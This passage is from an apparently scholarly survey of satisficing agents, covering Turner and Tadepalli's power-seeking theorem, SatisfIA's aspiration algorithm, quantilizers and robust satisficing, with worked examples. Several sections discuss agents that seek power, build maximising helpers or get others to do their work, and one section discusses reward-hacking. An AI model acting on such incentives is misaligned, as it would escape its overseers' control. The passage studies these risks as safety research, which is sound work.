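Averaged over the six orders, both agents survive two thirds of the time. The satisficer is never more likely to die than to survive, even when death is its best outcome. Turner and Tadepalli state that two thirds of the orders strictly favour survival for both agents. This is wrong for the satisficer, since their own figures show that a third favour survival and the rest are ties, but their theorem still holds.

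In the theorem, a larger set of options contains n copies of a smaller one if there are n separate ways to swap outcomes that turn the smaller set into part of the larger. The swaps must also leave the full set of available options unchanged. The fruits contain two copies of death, because one can swap death with the cherry or with the apple. If these conditions hold, then for any utility function, consider all the ways to rearrange its values among the outcomes: for each one that makes the agent more likely to choose from the smaller set, at least n make it more likely to choose from the larger.

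This holds for any agent whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options, including maximisers, satisficers, agents that pick the best of a few random options and agents that minimise utility. Turner and Tadepalli call such agents retargetable, because changing the utility function can redirect them from one outcome to another. Turner and Tadepalli count an action as seeking power if it keeps many outcomes reachable, as staying alive usually does.

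The result assumes, among other things, that the agent chooses among final outcomes and can bring about the one it chooses. Choosing a random outcome is different from moving at random at every step, which would soon kill Pac-Man. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning a steering wheel at random. For the same reason, weak learning algorithms may show no such tendency. An older algorithm called DQN never learns to leave the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of reward can redirect it to outcomes outside that room. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be easier to redirect, though they call this speculation.

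The theorem also counts rearrangements of a utility function without weighting them by how likely a designer is to choose them, so "most utility functions" does not mean "most goals that people will give to machines". People choose goals for a purpose, and they may know enough about the task to avoid the troublesome ones. But many useful goals require an agent to stay in operation and obtain resources. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results do not prove that anyone will build agents that seek power over the world, and are no cause for concern if the agent shares human interests or is not retargetable.

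*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but finds that this idea is more likely to predict behaviour if agents have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This qualification is especially relevant to satisficers, because an agent with a modest aspiration and modest opportunities may have many acceptable plans that involve no unusual power.

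### Which agents the arguments apply to

This example compares a quasi-satisficer, which gets credit for any surplus, with a capped agent and a two-sided agent. All three have a single objective with an aspiration of 4 and score each result before averaging. Each can do the job itself, do it and check the work, or build a helper that maximises the objective. If any of these plans fails, the agent is left with 0.

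| Plan | Result if it succeeds | Chance of failure | Quasi-satisficer | Capped agent | Two-sided agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the job | 4 | 1% | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Do it and check | 4 | 0.1% | −0.004 | −0.004 | −0.004 |
| Build a maximising helper | 400 | 0.1% | 395.6 | −0.004 | −395.6 |

The quasi-satisficer builds the helper. Armstrong's argument isn't needed to show this, because the quasi-satisficer already maximises a score that rises without limit. Extra certainty is only a small part of what it gains from the helper.

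The capped agent has no use for 400 units, but it prefers the helper to doing the job without checking, because the helper is less likely to fail. It is indifferent between the helper and checking the work itself, but it would prefer a helper that was even slightly more reliable. So the incentive for certainty can make a maximiser attractive even to a capped agent, which gets no credit for a surplus. A satisficer that accepts any expected capped score of at least −0.05 would accept all three plans. Armstrong's argument applies most directly to this satisficer.

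The two-sided agent rejects the helper because the helper would far overshoot the level. A reader of Armstrong's post made this point with the example of an agent that wants the expected number of paper clips to be between 8 and 11, and so would refuse to become a paper-clip maximiser. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximiser, of a utility function with an upper limit. Both are right, because the two-sided agent has a reason not to maximise the quantity but still maximises closeness to the level. It might therefore build a helper that goes to extremes to hold the quantity at 4.

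Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers all three agents in principle, since each maximises the expected value of a score. It would not directly cover a version that averages outcomes before scoring them, because the score of an average is not an expected utility. The theorem also assumes that any outcome can be given any score, and a user who can change only the aspirations cannot assign scores that freely. For example, no reference point makes a quasi-satisficer prefer A to B, and a capped agent can at most be indifferent between them. If keeping its options open improves every listed objective, a quasi-satisficer will do so whatever aspirations the user sets, which is a stronger tendency than the theorem predicts. The agent may have no such tendency if keeping its options open improves none of the objectives.

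The two-sided agent is the easiest of the three to redirect, because the user can make it choose any attainable outcome by setting the levels to match that outcome. If users picked levels at random from all attainable outcomes, and most of these required the agent to gain power first, it would usually have to gain power. The agent has less reason to gain power if the user picks levels it can reach by ordinary means, though extra power may still make it more certain to reach them.

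## Agents designed to meet an aspiration and go no further

An agent that stops at its aspirations still needs a rule for choosing among the options that meet them, because a capped score leaves those options tied. Quasi-satisficing's rule is to keep improving. Researchers in AI safety and operations research have proposed other rules that give up some or all of that improvement for the sake of caution.

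### An aspiration as a set of acceptable averages

The most detailed design of this kind comes from the SatisfIA project. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024, corrected February 2025) describe an agent that acts in a series of steps. The designer picks one or more metrics, which change with each step. The user then names a set of acceptable totals, called the aspiration set. The agent must act so that its expected totals, meaning the averages over all possible chance outcomes, fall inside this set.

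In one of their examples, a shopper wants ten oranges or apples, in any combination, for at most one euro each. If o is the number of oranges, a the number of apples and c the cost, the aspiration set contains every combination with

o ≥ 0, a ≥ 0, o + a = 10 and c ≤ 10.

An average of eleven pieces of fruit would miss this aspiration, and an average cost of six euros is no better than one of nine. The agent has no general reason to prefer more of any metric, so the metrics are not objectives in the sense used so far.

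This gives the user something that no reference point can. If the user asks for an average of exactly (4,4), the agent must choose A every time, even though B dominates it. A's values add up to 8 and every other option's add up to at least 11, so any chance of choosing another option would raise the average sum above 8.

### Working out what is feasible

Before acting, the agent calculates which average totals it can still reach. It starts from the end of the task, where nothing more can change, and works backwards with two formulas:

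Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′ | s,a) × [f(s,a,s′) + V(s′)]

V(s) = every mixture Σ p(a) × Q(s,a)

V(s) is the set of average future totals that the agent can reach from situation s, and Q(s,a) is the set it can reach if it takes action a first. P is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, f is the resulting change in the metrics, and p(a) is the probability that the agent chooses action a. The formulas resemble the Bellman equation but compute whole sets of values instead of the single best one. They work because averages add up from step to step, unlike the minimum in an achievement function.

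Suppose a robot has two days to collect firewood, and its user wants an average of five loads. On the second day it can add any number of loads from 0 to 5. On the first day it has three choices.

| First action | Loads on the first day | Average totals still feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0 | 0 to 5 |
| Order a truck | 4 or 0, with equal chances | 2 to 7 |
| Haul wood all day | 5 | 5 to 10 |

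The truck brings two loads on average, so adding the second day's 0 to 5 gives a range of 2 to 7. Over both days, the robot can reach any average from 0 to 10. All three actions, including resting, are compatible with a target of 5.

### Passing the aspiration forward

After each step, the agent needs a new aspiration for the rest of the task. In Dima and colleagues' general scheme, an agent choosing among actions gives each one an aspiration, and the average of these must lie within its current aspiration. When it takes an action, it gives each possible result an aspiration, and the average of these, plus the changes in the metrics, must lie within that action's aspiration. Every new aspiration must also be feasible.

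Under these conditions, if the agent meets its aspiration on average in every later situation, it also does so in the present one. This holds at each step from the last back to the first, so the agent fulfils any feasible aspiration on average, provided that its model of the environment is correct.

For a target that is a single number, the algorithm keeps the target's relative position. If the robot orders the truck, its target of 5 lies three fifths of the way from 2 to 7. On the second day it aims three fifths of the way from 0 to 5, which is 3 loads, whether or not the truck came. It ends with either 7 loads or 3, never 5, but the average meets the target of 5.

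The robot could have made up for its luck by adding 1 load after a delivery and 5 after a failure, so that the total was always 5. The guarantee holds whether or not the robot does this, so a user who wants a reliable total has to ask for more than the right average.

### Mixing a free choice with a counteracting one

Sometimes no single action meets the aspiration exactly. Suppose the robot has one day left, an aspiration of 5 loads on average, and can only collect 0, 4, 6 or 10. It first picks any action, say 4. Because 4 is too low, it then picks a counteracting action from those that are too high, and chooses at random between the two with probabilities that make the average 5.

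| Free choice | Counteracting choice | Chance of the free choice | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 5/6 | 5 |
| 0 | 6 | 1/6 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 1/2 | 25 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the target of 5. It is 1 for an even mixture of 4 and 6, which always misses by one, and 25 for an even mixture of 0 and 10, which always misses by five. Both mixtures average 5, so they meet the aspiration equally well. When a mixture of two results averages the target, its variance is the distance from the target to the lower result times the distance to the higher result, so the robot can keep the variance small by choosing results close to the target on both sides.

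A range gives the agent more freedom than a single number. If the user accepts any average from 4.5 to 5.5, the robot can choose 4 with 75% probability and 6 with 25% probability, for an average of 4.5. The algorithm makes the free choice as likely as the aspiration allows, because the designer can use that choice to bring in other considerations.

A user can also ask for at least a certain amount by setting the top of the range to the highest average the agent could reach. The agent then starts out as a satisficer. But the algorithm may narrow the range during the task, and the upper end can drop below the highest average still available. After that, maximising is no longer an acceptable way to finish the task.

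### Several metrics at once

With several metrics, the set of feasible average totals can have a great many corners. Dima and colleagues simplify it by calculating a few reference policies, one more than the number of metrics. These policies' average totals are the corners of a simplex, which is a line segment for one metric, a triangle for two and a tetrahedron for three. Every point inside the simplex is feasible because the agent can mix the reference policies. The algorithm ignores feasible average totals outside it.

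At each step, the agent then does the following:

1. For each corner of the simplex, it picks a candidate action that pulls the average towards that corner. It also picks one candidate freely from all the available actions.
2. It shifts a copy of its current aspiration set into the range that is feasible after each candidate, and shrinks the copy if it doesn't fit.
3. It calculates probabilities that keep the average of these copies inside the current aspiration set and make the free candidate as likely as possible.
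4. It draws one of the candidates at random and carries it out.

Suitable probabilities always exist, because the centre of the aspiration set lies inside the simplex and pulls towards all the corners can cancel out.

Shrinking the aspiration sets leaves more room for the free candidate now but fewer acceptable ways to continue later. Dima and colleagues suggest a schedule that uses up the room evenly, so that half the area is left after five of ten steps and a single point remains at the end. They illustrate it with an agent that moves around a five-by-five grid for ten steps while two metrics change according to the square it enters. In this run, the final point was still inside the original aspiration set, but one run doesn't show how often chance would carry the total outside it.

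The method requires fairly little computation. Preparing for a task takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions between situations. Each later step takes time proportional to the number of actions, regardless of the number of situations. If the aspiration set is itself a simplex, the time per step grows at most with the fourth power of the number of metrics.

How long it takes to find reference policies whose simplex contains the target is an open question. Dima and colleagues tested this on random environments with two actions per step and about a million possible endings, running 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics from one to eight. The average number of policies they had to try was always below twice the number of metrics plus one. They conjecture, but have not proved, that this number also grows in proportion to the number of metrics in other well-behaved environments.

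### Spending the freedom on safety

The algorithm lets the designer choose the candidates by any criterion without losing the guarantee. One obvious criterion is low variance. A simple way to apply it is to prefer actions whose own aspirations are close to the current one, as 4 and 6 are to 5. A more accurate way is to calculate the variance of the final total, but this requires working out how the agent will behave for the rest of the task.

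The simple kind of criterion, which looks only at the present step, can make extreme actions unavoidable even though it is meant to prevent them. Suppose a robot has to collect 10 loads in four days, can collect up to 5 a day, and prefers to change as little as possible each day. It will do nothing for the first two days and then have to work at its limit for the last two.

Another criterion, disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried to, or if it broke down. The agent calculates it backwards from the end of the task:

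H(s) = log Σ exp H(s,a)

Here H(s,a) is the disorder still possible after action a, including any randomness in the action's result. If every action has only one possible result, H is the logarithm of the number of possible courses of action. An agent with two steps left and three actions at each has nine possible courses of action, so its disordering potential is log 9, or about 2.2. If only one action were available at each step, the potential would be zero. An agent that prefers low values tends to avoid situations in which it could do many different things, which Dima and colleagues relate loosely to avoiding power.

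Disordering potential depends on how many futures an agent could bring about, regardless of how harmful they are. A button that reliably destroys a forest adds as much to it as a button that turns on a lamp. Keeping it low therefore gives some protection against an agent with wide-ranging control, but not against a single dangerous action.

A further criterion compares the agent with a default policy, perhaps one learned from people doing similar tasks. The penalty for each action is the logarithm of how much more often the agent takes it than the default policy does. If people take an action 1 per cent of the time and the agent takes it half the time, the penalty is log 50, or about 3.9. *MONA* (2025), a study of how to stop AI agents from exploiting flaws in their rewards over several steps, points out that an agent's distance from a safe policy does not measure risk. If people rarely take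 either of two actions, and the agent takes both more often by the same factor, the penalty is the same even if one is harmless and the other catastrophic.

Dima and colleagues advise against using any of these criteria to settle the choice completely, since optimising a criterion can have unintended consequences of its own. They suggest adding them up into a loss and drawing candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to

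exp(−β × loss).

If three actions have losses of 1, 2 and 5 and β is 1, their probabilities are about 72, 27 and 1 per cent. At β = 0 the agent would ignore the losses, and at a very high β it would almost always take the first action. The argument for randomness is that an action picked at random from the adequate ones is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. That is plausible if harmful actions are rare among the adequate ones. But if most adequate plans involve gaining power, as Turner and Tadepalli's results suggest they might, random choice will usually pick one that does.

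### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only averages, and an average can be acceptable even when every possible result is terrible. SatisfIA gives the example of asking a system that manages the climate to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing the world's GDP. Leaving GDP aside, an even chance of seven degrees of warming or five degrees of cooling would meet the temperature aspiration, because the average is one degree of warming.

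A metric can record whether an event has happened, and its average is then the event's probability. The user could rule out the gamble by asking the algorithm for a probability of at most 1 per cent that the temperature leaves the range. However, the user has to think of the event in advance and describe it in a form the model can recognise.

The environment also has to be finite, known to the agent and acyclic, meaning the agent can never return to an earlier situation. An agent on a grid can still return to a square if the designer counts the same square at a later step as a new situation, though this multiplies the number of situations. Needing to know the probabilities is a bigger limitation. If the firewood truck comes one time in four, not one time in two as the robot assumes, the robot that orders it and then adds 3 loads will average 4 loads instead of 5.

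The theorem also does not show that the acceptable policies are safe. It covers only the listed metrics, and an agent can meet its target for those while using up something else, as the recommendation system could. An agent could also meet its target by getting other agents to do its work. SatisfIA acknowledges in a footnote that a non-maximising agent might cause someone else to maximise, but leaves a rule against this outside the project's scope.

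The project has published little evidence about how its agents behave. Dima and colleagues tested their algorithm's mechanics and speed but did not compare its side effects with those of a maximiser. *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, a report on a two-month internship under Heitzig, describes an earlier attempt to have agents learn by trial and error to achieve a given average gain. The agents showed promise in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among a few uncertain rewards, but fell short in more complex settings. SatisfIA attributed these difficulties mainly to the learning algorithms and switched to planning with a known model. Dima and colleagues later mention preliminary experiments with a single metric that suggest learning can work.

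Heitzig's later work partly returns to an objective where more is better. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an agent that increases people's ability to achieve a wide range of goals, now and in the future. The measure of this ability gives extra weight to people with little power, and the agent doesn't need to know what any particular person wants. The agent maximises the measure only softly, which leaves some randomness in its choices. This departs significantly from SatisfIA's working hypothesis against maximising, though the concern about full maximisation remains.

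### Quantilizers

A quantilizer uses the surplus differently, by drawing at random from the best part of a list of ordinary actions. Jessica Taylor introduced the idea in a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the designer supplies a base distribution, which might be the probability that a person would take each action. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one from the top fraction q, in proportion to the base distribution.

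If q is 0.1, the agent draws from the top 10 per cent, so no action can be more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. This also limits harm that isn't counted in the utility function. If that harm is never negative, its average is at most 1/q times the average under the base distribution. Suppose one ordinary plan in a thousand causes a hidden loss of 100. In the worst case, that plan ranks first and the agent picks it one time in a hundred, which raises the average loss from 0.1 to 1.

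| Fraction kept | Greatest chance of the harmful plan | Greatest average loss |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Top 10% | 1% | 1 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 10 |
| Top 0.1% | 100% | 100 |

Taylor proved that no other rule with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected utility. The randomness is essential. *When to use quantilization* points out that an agent that instead subtracts a penalty for unusual actions and takes the best one tends to settle on a single action, which could contain all the hidden harm.

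Quantilizing also partly answers the worry that a satisficer might build a maximiser, because a quantilizer will rarely build one if people rarely do. This protection depends on the base distribution, and people already delegate a lot of work to optimising software.

The bound gets weaker when the agent quantilizes at every step. If it draws from the top tenth ten times in a row, a harmful sequence can become up to ten billion times as likely as in the base distribution. The designer could avoid this by quantilizing over complete policies, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations. This is one reason SatisfIA looked for a method that works step by step.

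*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee requires a limit on how far an action's true value can exceed its stated reward. Without that limit, hidden benefits can mask hidden losses. Suppose people choose equally often between an action with a hidden loss of 1,000 and one with a hidden benefit of 1,000. The average hidden effect is zero, but a quantilizer that keeps the top half might choose only the harmful action. If neither hidden losses nor hidden benefits are limited, pure imitation is the only strategy with a guarantee. If only hidden losses are limited, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation.

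Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed reward. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although its real task was to keep going and cover ground. The agent that maximised the reward leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximisers on the real goal in all three tasks. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, keeping the top 1 per cent was substantially better in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in a hill-climbing task and a pinball game.

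Pinball, the only one of the three with a theoretical guarantee, had only 380 recorded games, so a quantilizer that keeps the top 1 per cent has about four to learn from. The small sample may partly explain the poor result, since the theory assumes that the agent knows the whole base distribution.

Some researchers doubt that limiting optimisation is worthwhile. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that it would significantly reduce performance, because it restricts the agent's planning everywhere, even where a strong plan would be harmless. *MONA* adds that it is hard to judge what counts as good enough. The hopping task shows that limited optimisation can sometimes beat both alternatives, but the task is very different from a system that has to compete commercially with maximisers. The idea is still under discussion. *Fragility of Value under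 Imperfect Alignment* (2026) shows how maximising a slightly wrong objective can end in catastrophe even after strong tests, and names quantilizers as one possible way forward.

### Robust satisficing

In operations research, robust satisficing uses the surplus as protection against an inaccurate forecast. The user sets a target, and the method looks for the plan whose shortfall grows most slowly as reality moves away from the forecast. In formal terms, it chooses the plan with the smallest κ for which

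shortfall from the target ≤ κ × distance from the forecast

in every case the analyst considers. The smallest such κ for a plan is its fragility.

Suppose a forest owner wants an income of 4, and timber prices may fall by up to four points below the forecast. One plan brings in 8 at the forecast price and loses 2 for each point prices fall. Another brings in 5 and loses 0.5 per point.

| Plan | Income at the forecast price | Income after a four-point fall | Fragility with a target of 4 |
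|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 5 | 3 | 0.25 |

An owner who trusts the forecast and wants as much as possible would choose the first plan, and a robust satisficer would choose the second. With a target of 3, the second plan never falls short, so its fragility is zero. With a target of 6, the second plan falls short even if the forecast is right. The first plan reaches that target if the forecast is right, but its fragility rises to 1.5. A modest aspiration therefore lets the owner choose a safer plan.

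*Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (2023) contrasts robust satisficing, in which the analyst specifies an acceptable result, with worst-case optimisation, which usually requires the analyst to say in advance how wrong the forecast might be. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) also treats the target as the user's main input, and limits how far the actual result can miss it relative to the prediction error.

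Machine-learning researchers have adopted the method for systems that must handle unfamiliar data. *Iterative Robust Satisficing* trains neural networks to reach a set level of performance on familiar data and then to lose as little performance as possible as the data change. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) combines several models in a similar way to protect against changes in how common each category is. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) shows that a looser target makes the system less sensitive to change but adds a penalty of its own. If the data stay the same, the user has accepted a weaker target without any benefit.

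In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) consider a more philosophical objection to robust satisficing as a guide to long-term policy, where nobody can assign reliable probabilities. They ask whether the approach is plausible only because it implicitly relies on probabilities. The forest example illustrates the problem, because limiting the fall in prices to four points is a judgement that larger falls are too unlikely to matter.

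For an AI agent, the method's main weakness is that it protects only the target. Like a capped score, it gives the agent a reason to guard against ever more remote threats. This incentive ends only when fragility reaches zero, which may never happen if the designer sets no limit on the errors to consider.

### The same request under each rule

The choice among the six options depends heavily on the rule. The user asks for (4,4) and has again forgotten to list wildlife. The quantilizer starts from a base distribution in which all six options are equally likely, ranks them by their prototype scores and keeps the top half. For robust satisficing, each recorded value might be up to 3 too high. The SatisfIA agent has to average exactly (4,4). The last column shows what would happen if A and B swapped wildlife values.

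| Rule | Choice | Average wildlife | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-satisficing | B | 2 | 9 |
| Robust satisficing | B | 2 | 9 |
| Quantilizer | B, C or F, equally often | 5.7 | 8 |
| SatisfIA's algorithm | A | 9 | 2 |

Robust satisficing gives the same result as quasi-satisficing here because B's surplus is also the largest safety margin. SatisfIA's algorithm does best in one case and worst in the other.

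None of the rules takes wildlife into account, but two of them could without anyone adding it to the list. A quantilizer's base distribution and SatisfIA's default policy can both come from records of what people did, and those people may have cared about things they never wrote down. If foresters had chosen B in only one case in a hundred, a quantilizer that keeps the top half would choose it at most 2 per cent of the time.
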